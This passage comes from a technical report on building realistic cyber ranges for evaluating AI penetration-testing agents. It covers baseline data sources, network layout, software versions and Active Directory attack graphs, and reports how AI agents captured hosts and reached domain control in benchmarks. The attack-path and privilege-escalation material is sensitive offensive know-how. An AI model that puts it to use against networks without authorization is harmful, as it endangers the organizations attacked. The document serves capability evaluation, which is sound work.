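Each metric on the working list needs a comparison figure from real organizations. The organizations a range represents are its reference population, and the data from them that evaluators compare with the range is the baseline. "A realistic enterprise" is too vague to identify a population, because what is normal varies with sector, size, country, cloud use and security maturity (how systematically an organization manages its security). Builders have to specify at least these five characteristics.

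### The same range can be typical or odd

In 2025, 52.7% of EU enterprises paid for cloud services, but the share was 79.2% in Finland and 17.8% in Bulgaria, according to Eurostat figures reported by the news site EUbusiness. A range with no cloud services therefore resembles about 82% of Bulgarian firms in this respect and about 21% of Finnish ones. Use of enterprise resource planning software, which runs a company's accounts, orders and stock, varies with firm size. It is used by 41% of small EU firms and 89% of large ones, according to Eurostat figures in the Politis newspaper article *Cyprus Close to EU Average in E-Business App Use*. A range with a server for this software therefore resembles most large firms in this respect, but a minority of small ones.

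Security maturity also rises with size. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 21% of micro businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 57% of medium-sized and 76% of large ones.

Even "the typical firm" is ambiguous. Excluding sole traders, 81% of UK businesses are micro businesses, which have fewer than ten staff, and another 16% are small, according to DSIT's technical report on the survey. The typical British business might have half a dozen computers, so the example range, which has 24 machines, would represent it poorly. An evaluator who cares about where the typical employee works, or which firms' failure would do the most harm, would choose much larger organizations.

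Organizations of the same sector, country and rough size can still have different networks. *On Generating and Labeling Network Traffic with Realistic, Self-Propagating Malware* (2021) describes sensor data from the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, two large universities in the same US state. Their networks differ in topology, services and normal behavior.

Statisticians and philosophers call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. People estimate how likely something is in a particular case from how often it happens in similar cases, but every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. For example, 25% of all British businesses have a formal incident response plan, but 57% of medium-sized ones do, and the share is probably different again among medium-sized manufacturers. A British manufacturer with 60 employees belongs to all three classes. The narrowest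 class usually resembles the firm most closely, but it has the least data. DSIT's sample includes 296 medium-sized businesses, or about 30 per sector if they were spread evenly over ten sectors, and DSIT does not report figures for effective samples below 30.

An evaluator has an easier task than an insurer pricing a policy for one particular firm, because the evaluator can choose the population before building the range. Any population is acceptable as long as the builders match it to their claim, write it down before they collect data, and publish it with the results so that readers can judge whether their own firm belongs to it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* treats evidence as limited if it comes from a population that differs materially from the one the claim is about.

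The builders of the example range might restrict their population to private UK firms with 50 to 249 staff that run their own directory service and have nobody watching the alerts. Limiting the population to the UK lets them use the British survey as a baseline. To estimate a success rate, they also need variants of the range, for example some that require a second login factor and some that don't. A single range that copies the average on every dimension can end up with a combination of features that hardly any firm has. With several variants, evaluators can report the agent's success rate for each one and then weight the rates by how common each type of firm is.

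### Logs from a working laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has released some of the most detailed public data from a working organization. Its *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* (2015) covers 58 consecutive days and 1.65 billion events from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. The events include logons, programs starting and stopping, lookups of machine names, and traffic between machines. The release also marks break-ins by a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker. *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (Turcotte, Kent and Hash, 2017) describes a later release from the same laboratory, with about 90 days of Windows logs and router records.

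A builder can calculate several baseline figures from these logs, such as logons per user per working day. The traffic rises and falls with the five-day week, so scripted users who are as busy on Sundays as on weekdays would not match it. The 2015 release has 1.4 computers per user, while the example range has 0.4 machines per account. That gap does not show that the range is wrong, because Los Alamos has more than 700 times as many computers as the range and is very different from a medium-sized firm. The logs contain billions of events, but they describe only one organization.

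Logs also miss whatever stayed idle while the laboratory was recording. An account that nobody used for 58 days does not appear in the logon records, and Los Alamos kept failed logons only for users who also logged on successfully at some point. Forgotten accounts are therefore largely missing from the data, though an attacker may find them useful. Router records similarly show which machines exchanged traffic, but not which ones the firewalls would have allowed to. Turcotte and colleagues also have packets in only one direction for 57% of the connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most office traffic, largely because the laboratory had set its routers to export one direction on many routes.

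The laboratory replaced most names with codes to protect its staff and network. The codes are consistent across the files, so researchers can still see who logs on where, for example by following user U147 from one machine to another. But Turcotte and colleagues replaced network addresses with host names where they could and then turned these into random identifiers, which hides which machines share a network segment. They also removed version numbers from program names, so that flashplayerplugin\_20\_0\_0\_286.exe became flashplayerplugin\_VERSION.exe. This helps researchers who look for unusual behavior, because an update no longer looks like a new program, but it leaves range builders with no data on the software versions dimension.

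### Logs from test networks

A large, professionally formatted set of logs may still come from a network where nobody works. In September 2019, contractors for DARPA, the US defense research agency, recorded 17.4 billion events on a network of Windows 10 machines, which a red team attacked during the last three days of recording. Researchers use this data set, called OpTC, to develop and test intrusion detectors. It has more than ten times as many events as the 2015 Los Alamos release. In *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset in Cyber Threat Detection*, Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin (2021) concluded that it represents the real world "to a high degree of accuracy".

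The users, however, were scripts. *Stepping out of Flatland* (2023), which searches the data for patterns of behavior, describes a simulated network "scripted to mimic daily user activities" such as downloading files from emails, editing files and browsing. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, lists the harmless activity as synthetic in the *OpTC* entry of its dataset catalogue. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) report in *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC* that this activity has no documentation, but they show a log entry in which a Python program launches a command that deletes a scheduled task named KickoffAutoLoginRandom. The task was presumably part of the system that logged the simulated users in.

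OpTC is therefore a record of a range. If the builders of the example range find that their logons per user match OpTC's, they have compared one script with another. Anjum and colleagues compared OpTC with the Los Alamos releases on size, duration, number of hosts, types of record and amount of detail, but they did not check whether the scripts behaved like employees. They also argued that the share of malicious events, about 0.0016%, is consistent with real networks. But that share depends on how long the organizers ran the scripts and how much the red team did, so it is not evidence that the other events resemble office work.

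Majorczyk and colleagues also found errors in the data set's records of 40% of the processes (running programs). After a month of computing to correct them, the records of 28% still had errors. DARPA had warned in its release note, *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*, that the data was "practically guaranteed to be imperfect" because research prototypes had produced it. Sources also disagree on how much the data set covers. Anjum and colleagues list six days and 1,000 hosts, Majorczyk and colleagues list nine days, and the German catalogue lists data from only 500 of the 1,000 hosts.

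Researchers still use scripted activity to represent normal work. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) uses ten harmless scenarios from OpTC to test language models that investigate attacks. Five of them are 60-second windows from machines with no documented attack. A model that raises no alarm on these windows has recognized scripted activity as harmless, which may be easier than recognizing that an accountant's installation of unfamiliar software is harmless. *TPPR* (2025), which uses other public data sets from DARPA, notes that they contain less noise than real enterprise logs.

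Builders should therefore find out who or what produced the normal activity in a data set before they treat it as a baseline. The normal activity in UNSW-NB15, another public set, came from a commercial traffic generator that ran for 31 hours in a small emulated network, according to *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019).

### Government surveys of firms

Official surveys are useful mainly because statisticians choose the firms at random. DSIT's contractor questioned 2,112 UK businesses by telephone and online between August and December 2025. The survey excludes sole traders, businesses without any IT, and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so its results don't cover public hospitals. In the survey, 81% of businesses reported up-to-date malware protection, 73% restricted administrator rights, 47% required two-factor authentication, and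 32% had used security monitoring tools in the past year.

The margin of error is at most 2.6 percentage points for all businesses. For the 296 medium-sized ones, it is somewhat more than 5.7 points when the answer is close to 50%, because the sample is weighted.

Random selection does not guarantee accurate answers. DSIT warns that firms may give answers that make them look good, and that they can report only the attacks they have noticed. Although the interviewers asked for the person with the most responsibility for cyber security, 22% of businesses did not know whether they had cyber insurance.

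The survey's units also differ from those in the working list. The survey counts firms with malware protection, while the range needs the share of machines that have it. A firm that truthfully answers yes may have protection on 45 of its 50 machines, and an attacker may get in through one of the other five.

DSIT also ran a longitudinal survey of mainly larger organizations, which would suit the example range better. Its final wave, in the summer of 2025, covered 521 businesses. For other European countries, Eurostat publishes figures on cloud use, security and incidents by size, industry and region. According to Statistics Estonia, all EU member states use the same method and survey firms with ten or more staff. In Estonia, email, office software, file storage and accounting software are among the most widely used paid cloud services, so a range for that population needs a variant without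 its own mail server.

### Breach reports and vendor data

Breach reports collect cases from many organizations and show how attackers got in. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecom company's annual report, covers more than 31,000 security incidents at organizations in 145 countries, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. In its press release, Verizon says that 31% of the breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, and that this method overtook stolen credentials for the first time.

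Such a sample contains only organizations that suffered an incident, so it overstates how common dangerous flaws are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 firms run an outdated remote-access gateway. In a given year, 5% of those firms and 1% of the other 900 suffer a breach, so 5 victims have the gateway and 9 don't. A builder who relied on the victims would put the gateway in 36% of the range's variants, although only 10% of firms have it. Many incidents are also never reported outside the organization. In DSIT's survey, only 40% of the British businesses that had noticed a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one externally.

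Security companies can measure many firms continuously because their software already runs on the firms' machines. The data it collects, called telemetry, can include the versions, patches and alerts of every machine the product covers, which is the level of detail a range builder needs. But the sample includes only one vendor's customers. A firm that buys a product for finding flaws probably fixes more of them than a firm that doesn't, and even within a customer's network the data may omit an old server on which nobody installed the software.

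Evaluators who use a breach report alongside vendor data may also count the same evidence twice. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a post by scaveza on the forum of Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, says that the company again supplied data for Verizon's report on exploited flaws and how firms fix them, including the kind of data used to calculate patch times. If Tenable's own publications and Verizon's report agree on patching, it may be because both cover the same customers.

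### Directory assessments and penetration tests

In a directory security assessment, a consultant or a program lists the accounts, groups and permissions in an organization's directory service, along with the attack paths that lead to control of the domain. Unlike logs, an assessment includes accounts that nobody has used for years. The sample includes only organizations that asked for an assessment, and the direction of the bias is hard to guess because some are careful firms that check everything and others call a consultant after an intrusion. Publishers may also release only averages, which don't show the attack paths. Two firms can have the same number of administrators and the same average group size, even though only one has a path from an ordinary account to domain control.

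Penetration testers break into a network with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they used. Their findings come closest to what evaluators want to predict, because they come from attacks on live networks. But only 13% of British businesses had a penetration test in the year before DSIT's survey, and larger firms are more likely to carry out security checks of this general kind. Testers also usually leave alone any systems the contract excludes, and a tester who reaches the target in two days may never look for other routes, so the number of flaws in the report is a lower bound.

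Vulnerability audits are a less certain source of data than their name suggests. Of the 18% of businesses that had carried one out, 77% said it covered whether they had a cyber security strategy, which doesn't help anyone build the range's servers.

### Secrecy and age

Turcotte and colleagues note that organizations are reluctant to release data for security and privacy reasons and have little incentive to overcome these obstacles. The reluctance is reasonable, since an attacker could use a list of attack paths. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* cites an early analysis that called firm-level security an unusually sensitive subject and whose main result was a failed attempt at empirical validation. Other firms do not collect enough data to share.

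Secrecy also makes it harder to judge how old the data is. Los Alamos withheld the dates of the 58 days in its 2015 release. Turcotte and colleagues give a Flash Player plug-in as an example of a program name, and Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020. More importantly, only 17.8% of EU enterprises paid for cloud services in 2014, about a third of the share in 2025, so a network layout from that time may be a poor model for one today. Working hours have probably changed less than software, so old logs may still be a reasonable guide to when people log on. Verizon's report is much more recent, but its 2025 data predates the latest AI models.

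For each dimension on the working list, the table gives the best public source among the logs, surveys and breach reports. "None" means none of them contains a usable figure.

| Dimension | Best public source | Date | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology scale | Router records from Turcotte and colleagues | Released 2017 | One very large laboratory; segments hidden; connections made, not connections allowed |
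| Software versions | None | – | Los Alamos removed the version numbers |
| Identities and permissions | Accounts: Los Alamos National Laboratory; permissions: none | Released 2015, period secret | Only accounts in use appear |
| Files and credentials | None | – | – |
| Weaknesses | Routes of entry: Verizon; flaws per 100 hosts: none | 2025 | Only organizations that suffered an incident |
| User activity | Logons and program starts from Turcotte and colleagues; messages and file edits: none | Released 2017 | One laboratory |
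| Change over time | Patching: Verizon, partly with Tenable's data; staff accounts opened and closed: none | 2025 | Probably leans toward firms that scan for flaws |
| Defensive tooling | Presence of tools: DSIT; alerts and response times: none | August to December 2025 | Firms describe themselves; counts firms, not machines |

Vendor telemetry and directory assessments could fill some of these gaps, particularly for software versions and permissions, if their publishers state who is in the sample. For files and credentials, builders will probably have to collect their own baseline. They could write a script that a firm's staff run on its network and that returns only summary figures, such as the number of working passwords left in files per 100 machines. The staff can read the script and its output before sending anything. Without the raw data, the builders can't calculate new metrics later,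 and a sample of, say, ten volunteer firms would be small and probably unusually careful. But the figures would be recent, come from the right population, and use the same units as the range.

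## Measuring network size, layout and software versions

Size, layout and software versions are the easiest dimensions on the working list to measure, because a script can read most of them from the machines and firewalls. The builders of the example range should run the same script in the range and at the volunteer firms so that the two sets of figures are comparable.

### Five measures of size and layout

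| Measure | In the range | At a real firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Number of machines, split into workstations and servers | The same, from a scan or the firm's equipment list |
| Segments | Number of segments, and share of segment pairs that can exchange traffic | The same, from the firewall rules |
| Reachable services per position | Number of services that accept a connection from a given machine | The same, from a scan that starts on the same kind of machine |
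| Shortest intended path | Fewest machines an attacker must capture to reach the target, counting the target | No exact counterpart; the route that penetration testers took |
| Decoy share | Share of hosts on no intended attack path | No exact counterpart; at most the share of hosts on none of the testers' routes |

A position is a machine that the attacker controls, and a service is a program that accepts network connections, such as file sharing or remote desktop. Suppose each of the 18 workstations in the example range offers two services and each of the 6 servers offers three. If nothing restricts traffic, an agent on one workstation can reach 17 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 52 services. If a firewall blocks connections between workstations and allows them to reach only two services on each of four servers, the agent can reach 8 services, although the range still has 24 hosts.

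To find the shortest intended path, the builders draw an arrow from one machine to another wherever an attacker who controls the first can use a planted weakness to capture the second. Then they count the machines on the shortest chain of arrows to the target. Agents may find a shorter route through weaknesses the builders did not plant, so the builders should also record the route each successful run took. At a real firm, the length of the penetration testers' route is an upper limit on the shortest path, since the testers may have missed a shorter one.

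Path length has a large effect on results. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ranges that AI agents built by linking known software flaws into paths of three machines, each in a deeper network segment. The researchers kept only the ranges in which an agent with exploit instructions completed the whole attack. They then tested four models, telling them which flaws each target had but giving them no exploit instructions. The best model, Kimi-K3, captured the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. About 13% of the runs that reached each later machine failed there. If that rate continued, Kimi-K3 would complete a six-machine path in about 37% of runs. The weakest model, GPT-5.6-Luna, captured the first machine in 44.3% of runs and all three in 23.5%.

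### Why the host count misleads

The 510 hosts in TermiBench, a test of AI penetration testers, are separate test cases rather than one network. Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shell or Nothing*, built them from 30 software flaws. Each flaw appears on an average of 17 hosts, which differ in the harmless services that run beside the vulnerable one. The agent's task is to take control of a host, and the benchmark does not test movement between hosts. Jiang and colleagues' count of 1,148 ranges should be interpreted with similar care, since the ranges consist of 287 attack paths, each in four network sizes, and share five basic layouts.

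Even in a single network, an attacker may be unable to reach many of the hosts. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) tests AI attackers in a simulator called Cyberwheel, with networks of 100 and 1,010 hosts. An attacker can move between segments in the smaller network, but the larger one has no connections between segments, so the attacker can never reach hosts outside the segment where it starts.

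Machines also differ in how much there is to find on them. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, measures size by the number of kinds of service and the number of configuration items. Its test network has about ten kinds of service and 1,000 to 10,000 items, and it estimates that production networks are 100 to 1,000 times larger. A medium-sized firm's network is probably much smaller than that, but the builders of the example range could count configuration items too.

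*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing, discusses Incalmo, a project with ten test environments of 25 to 50 hosts. The review concludes that benchmarks of this kind can't yet support claims about large enterprise networks, because they are too simple and static as well as too small.

### How agents cope with decoys

In AgentCyberRange, built by Liu and colleagues, results vary widely between ranges of similar size. The eight ranges have three to seven segments and intended paths of three to six machines, and 67% to 83% of the hosts in each are decoys. Only a few pivot machines connect to more than one segment, so an agent has to capture one of them to reach deeper segments. Some ranges also have defensive software.

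Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and five other agent systems under the same limits. Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Qwen-3.7-Max and Kimi-2.6 ran in their makers' own harnesses. These five averaged 5.7% to 15.0%, against 31.7% for GPT-5.5. The top agents captured nearly every machine in some ranges but got no further than the entry point in others, and host count can't explain much of that difference.

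Liu and colleagues attribute the steps that agents wasted on decoys to poor choice of targets. Experienced human testers rank machines before attacking them, by the services they expose, the passwords they may hold and what they may lead to, but the agents often didn't. The agents also missed clues, for instance when they captured a company wiki but didn't search it properly for passwords. Liu and colleagues didn't count the wasted steps or run the same ranges without decoys, so their study can't show how much the decoys lowered the scores.

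Jiang and colleagues placed each three-machine path in networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible hosts, changing only the background machines. Between the smallest and largest networks, success rates fell by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points for all four models, while the median number of tool calls (the actions an agent takes) rose by 51% to 74%. Kimi-K3 fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, losing about a sixth of its successes, while GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 29.0% to 19.2%, losing about a third.

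The four models ranked in the same order at every size, so an evaluator who only wants to rank them could save money by using the small network. The small network is not suitable for estimating a success rate, because the claim about the example range allows an error of ten points, and a mismatch in background machines like the one Jiang and colleagues tested could alone cause an error that large.

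The time limit may account for part of the fall. Jiang and colleagues allowed about an hour, and in the largest networks the median run lasted 57 to 64 minutes for three of the four models. However, they had told the agents which flaws to attack. Agents that have to find the flaws themselves have more reason to examine background machines, so the extra machines might hurt their performance more.

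### Telling the agent about the layout or the flaws

Between the prompt that gives only the entry points and the one that also lists the flaws, Liu and colleagues tested a middle level. It adds only a network map, which lists the segments and the pivot machines that connect them. These are the average success rates over three attempts:

| Model | Entry points only | With the map | With the map and the flaws |
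|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

The map lowered the scores by an average of 0.9 points, and adding the list of flaws then raised them by an average of 9.1. The published figures are consistent with 41 scored targets and three attempts at each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 39 of 123 attempts without the map, 40 with the map, and 57 with both the map and the list of flaws. The difference of one success between the first two is well within the variation between runs.

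Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger benefit from the map, which raised their four models' success rates by 2.1 to 4.7 points. Adding the target services, the flaws and the necessary credentials raised the rates by a further 16.9 to 35.6 points.

A map probably helps so little in these ranges because a scan finds twenty machines quickly. A map might save an agent much more work in a network of several thousand machines. It also leaves every barrier in place, so the small gain doesn't show that layout is unimportant.

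The list of flaws shows the agent how to attack the vulnerable machines and also which machines are worth attacking, which exposes the decoys. Evaluators could separate these two kinds of help by adding a level that names the vulnerable machines but not their flaws. If most of the gain appeared at that level, the agents' main problem would be choosing targets, and the share of decoys would matter a great deal for fidelity. Otherwise, their main problem would be finding and exploiting flaws on machines they already suspect.

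### Taking an inventory of software

A software inventory lists each product on each machine, with the version and the date of the latest installed update. A script can collect this information from the operating systems' records of installed programs and updates. The date matters because Linux distributors often fix a flaw without moving to the program's next version, so an attack may work on only one of two servers with the same version number.

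The builders use the inventory to calculate the share of hosts on each version and compare it with the baseline. All 18 workstations in the example range run version A of their operating system. Suppose 60% of workstations at the firms it represents run version A, 30% run version B and 10% run version C. The differences are 40, 30 and 10 percentage points. The total variation distance is half their sum, or 40 points, which is the share of the range's workstations that would have to change version to match the baseline. If all 18 ran version C instead, the distance would be 90 points.

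The builders can reduce the distance to about 2 points by changing seven machines, so that 11 workstations run version A, 5 run B and 2 run C. An exact match is impossible because 60% of 18 workstations is 10.8. The six servers need a separate comparison because they run different products.

The distance doesn't measure how the versions are spread among firms. If every workstation's version were an independent draw from the baseline, about 85% of firms with 18 workstations would have at least one on version C (1 − 0.9^18). If one firm in ten ran version C on every workstation and the others never used it, only 10% of firms would have one. An agent that can only break into version C could therefore get into most firms in the first case but few in the second, even though the pooled baseline is the same. The builders need to know the mix of versions at each volunteer firm. If versions cluster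 by firm, they should build variants of the range that each run mostly one version, instead of mixing all three in every copy.

Builders of published ranges often don't choose the software mix to match a baseline. The flaws in Jiang and colleagues' ranges date from 2010 to 2026, and each flaw determines which version of a product the builders must install. Some firms run software that old, but only an inventory of real firms can show how many. Liu and colleagues ran their containers on a server with version 5.15 of the Linux kernel, the core that the containers share. A flaw in that kernel is therefore present on every host or on none, however varied the programs in the containers are.

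Mai and colleagues chose the harmless services in TermiBench at random from the 14 most common applications in a large scan of the internet. This is better than guessing, but such a scan covers only machines reachable from the internet, which excludes most of an office network. The limit of seven harmless services per host comes from data on home computing, so it is a weak guide to a company's servers.

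### Virtual machines and physical machines

Matching a firm's software exactly may not be enough if the software behaves differently on virtual machines. Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019) at Sandia National Laboratories in the US tested this in *Virtually the Same* by having one machine repeatedly request the same web page from another for up to 90 seconds. They ran the test on physical servers and on virtual machines, with pages of 500 bytes, 1 MB and 16 MB and network speeds of 1 and 10 gigabits per second (Gbps). On the virtual machines, they also compared two network drivers, the software that connects an operating system to its network card. The e1000 driver works with an imitation of a real card, while virtio is a faster design made for virtual machines. They repeated each test ten times and called two averages similar if they differed by no more than 10%, a threshold they describe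 as arbitrary.

| Measurement | Physical | Virtual, virtio | Virtual, e1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second, 500 bytes, 1 Gbps | 14,420 | 13,590 | 6,476 |
| Requests per second, 1 MB, 1 Gbps | 112 | 113 | 113 |
| Requests per second, 1 MB, 10 Gbps | 638 | 590 | 144 |
| Requests per second, 16 MB, 10 Gbps | 50.0 | 44.5 | 13.2 |
| Packets per request, 500 bytes, 1 Gbps | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
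| Packets per request, 1 MB, 1 Gbps | 67.7 | 77.3 | 105.7 |

With the virtio driver, the number of requests per second was within 10% of the physical servers' rate in every test except the largest page on the faster network. The e1000 driver did much worse in several tests, apparently because of a bug that made connections stall for multiples of 13 seconds. e1000 was the default in minimega, Sandia's tool for running virtual networks.

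The server sent the same number of bytes per request in every setup, but the number of packets differed. The researchers also recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. The requesting machine's pattern of calls was nearly identical on physical and virtual hardware. On the web server, up to 22% of the transitions between one call and the next appeared in one setup but not in another.

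The comparison covers only one very simple task, and the virtual machines ran on newer and more powerful servers than the physical tests used, so it doesn't isolate the effect of virtualization. In *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds*, Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues report on the wider project, which ran over 10,000 experiments on three clusters and produced more than half a petabyte of data. Once they collapsed repeated reading and waiting into single steps, many of the system-call sequences were identical. They also found that recording the data slowed the experiments by 5% to 13%, so heavy monitoring can itself change how a range behaves.

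These results are fairly reassuring for people evaluating agents, because an agent mostly reads the text that programs return, and in Sandia's test the same content arrived on both kinds of machine. The differences in packets and timing matter more if the range includes a network sensor that looks for unusual traffic, or if an attack works only when two events happen within a few milliseconds of each other.

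Builders can also check how much a result depends on their platform by repeating the experiment on another one. Tarman, Rollins and colleagues repeated another group's emulation study on a different testbed and proposed metrics for comparing the two sets of results.

Crowding is a bigger worry because range builders usually pack many virtual machines onto one server, whereas those in the main Sandia comparison had ample computing power. The Sandia team later ran up to 80 pairs of requesting and serving machines at once, and in early results, performance fell sooner than they expected. In an overloaded range, an agent's scan could time out and make a working service look closed. The builders of the example range can test for this by scanning it once while the machines are idle and again while all 24 are busy. If the second scan finds fewer services, they need a bigger server or fewer machines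 on it.

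## Measuring accounts, groups and permissions

A software inventory covers only part of what an attacker can use. In the enterprise scenario of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a network of about 20 hosts, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 13 hosts and took full control of 11. It used default passwords, reused passwords and the administrators' own tools, and exploited no software flaws. The builders of the example range therefore also have to compare its accounts and permissions with those at real firms.

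### How a directory service grants access

Servers called domain controllers hold Active Directory's records, known as objects, and check logins. Most user accounts belong to people, but some, called service accounts, belong to programs such as a nightly backup.

Administrators usually give rights to groups, and every member receives them. Groups can contain other groups. If the Sales group is a member of the Office group, and Office has administrator rights on a file server, every member of Sales has those rights, although the server's settings list only Office.

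Administrators can also delegate control over parts of the directory, for instance by letting the help desk reset the passwords of everyone in one department. They usually grant such a right over a container called an organizational unit. The objects inside inherit it, so one setting can cover thousands of accounts.

When someone logs on to a computer, the computer keeps data in memory that proves who they are. An attacker with full control of that computer may be able to use this data to impersonate that person. A trust between two domains lets accounts from one use resources in the other. Related domains can form a forest, which shares one overall configuration.

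### From a directory to a graph

BloodHound, a program from the security company SpecterOps, turns this information into a graph. Each account, group and computer is a node, and an edge from one node to another means that an attacker who controls the first can take control of the second or use its rights. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) contrasts this attack graph with the access graph that auditors use, which records only who may use what. If Carl administers a workstation where Dora is logged in, the access graph connects Carl to the workstation. The attack graph adds an edge from the workstation to Dora, because an attacker who controls Carl's account can use the workstation to take over hers.

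The edges of an attack graph also depend on software outside the directory. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed that VMware's ESXi, which runs virtual machines, gave full control to any directory group with a particular name, regardless of who created it. SpecterOps found real networks where very broad groups had a path to that one. VMware fixed version 8.0 but offered only a workaround for 7.0, so two firms with identical directories could have different attack graphs.

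Evaluators must therefore collect the data in the same way in the range and at real firms. *Introducing the Adversary Resilience Methodology* (Robbins, 2018) recommends one general collection followed by at least an hour of repeated checks for logged-in users. A longer collection finds more sessions, and so more edges. The version of BloodHound also affects the results, because the program has added many kinds of relationship since its release in 2016. Researchers often use far fewer kinds. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022) counts only group memberships, administrator rights on computers, and sessions.

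### Measures on a graph of eleven nodes

An invented firm has four employees' accounts (Ana, Ben, Carl and Dora), a backup service account, four groups and two machines. Ben left last year, but nobody closed his account, which belongs to no group with special rights. Dora is the domain administrator. The graph has ten edges:

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sales | Member |
| Sales | Office | Nested group |
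| Carl | Help desk | Member |
| Help desk | Office | Nested group |
| Office | File server | Administrator rights |
| File server | Backup account | Logged-in session |
| Backup account | Domain Admins | Member |
| Help desk | Workstation | Administrator rights |
| Workstation | Dora | Logged-in session |
| Dora | Domain Admins | Member |

Members of Domain Admins control the whole domain. Robbins measures exposure by the share of users and the share of computers with a path to this group, and by the average path length. The table below adds several other measures. Ana, Ben and Carl count as ordinary accounts.

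| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts per host | User and service accounts divided by machines | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| Nesting depth | Most groups in a chain of memberships starting from an ordinary account | 2 (Sales, Office) |
| Stale accounts | Share of accounts with no login in the past 90 days | 1/5 = 20% |
| Service accounts | Share of accounts that belong to programs | 1/5 = 20% |
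| Exposed accounts | Share of ordinary accounts with a path to Domain Admins | 2/3 = 67% |
| Path length | Average number of edges on those accounts' shortest paths | (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 |
| Distinct paths | Routes from ordinary accounts to Domain Admins that visit no node twice | 3 |
| Largest choke point | Highest share of shortest paths that pass through one intermediate node | 1/2 = 50% |
| Smallest cut | Fewest edges whose removal leaves no path | 2 |

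Carl has two routes, one through the workstation and one through the file server, and Ana has only the one through the file server. Ana's route and Carl's shorter one have no edge in common, so removing a single edge can't block both. Removing two is enough, for example by taking away Office's rights on the file server and stopping Dora from logging in to the workstation.

The average path length depends on which nodes are counted, even on a graph this small. Robbins averages over every node that has a path, including groups and computers, which gives 25/9, or about 2.8, instead of 4.5.

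Some measures also change with the size of the firm. If the firm hired 20 more salespeople, the number of distinct paths would rise from 3 to 23, the share of exposed accounts from 67% to 96%, and the largest choke point from 50% to 95%, but the smallest cut would still be two edges. Longer chains increase the number of paths even more. Ten consecutive steps with two alternatives each produce 1,024 paths, but an administrator could close them all by removing both alternatives at one step. The smallest cut is therefore a better basis than the number of paths for comparing the example range with a larger firm.

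Graph density, the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges, has the opposite problem because it tends to fall as a directory grows. *Defending Active Directory* gives the sizes of generated graphs for firms with 500 and 2,000 computers. The larger graph has more edges per node (3.1 against 2.3), but its density is about a third of the smaller one's.

### Ways to fill a test directory

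Some builders fill a directory with little more than names. Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's range, creates its users from name lists, according to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). Such users make the directory larger, but an agent finds nothing of interest unless somebody also gives them rights, sessions and files. Other methods supply at least some of the permissions:

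| Method | What it produces | Where the permissions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Active Directory (GOAD) | A working lab of five servers | Its makers planted examples of common weaknesses by hand |
| BadBlood | Thousands of objects in a working domain | Random choices that differ on every run |
| DBCreator | A graph only | Random choices; the user sets the numbers of computers and users |
| ADSimulator | A graph only | Random choices; the user can also set numbers of groups, organizational units, policies and trusts |
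| ADSynth | A graph only | Microsoft's design guidelines, plus a chosen rate of mistakes |
| LudusHound | A working lab | A real organization's directory data |

DBCreator, ADSimulator and ADSynth don't create accounts that anyone can log in to. Builders who use them still have to set up the accounts and rights in a real directory and log users in to the right machines.

Secframe's *BadBlood* claims that the tool's output resembles a real domain but describes no comparison with one. Each run produces a different directory, so evaluators should save one copy and restore it before every test. Otherwise, a difference between two agents' scores might come from the directories rather than the agents.

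DBCreator doesn't add administrators as the simulated firm grows. In *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022), DBCreator's graphs have seven administrator nodes at both 2,000 and 4,000 computers. ADSimulator is more adjustable, and *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) describes settings that mimic a real university's directory at a fraction of its size. But a generator can match the numbers of users and groups and still connect them in ways no administrator would.

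SpecterOps' *LudusHound* (2025) explains that most labs have one domain and a couple of workstations, and seldom include nested groups, logged-in sessions or excessive permissions. LudusHound avoids this by starting from real data. The builders would need a firm willing to share a map of its own attack paths, or to build the lab on its own premises and let evaluators run agents there.

### Testing a generated directory against a real one

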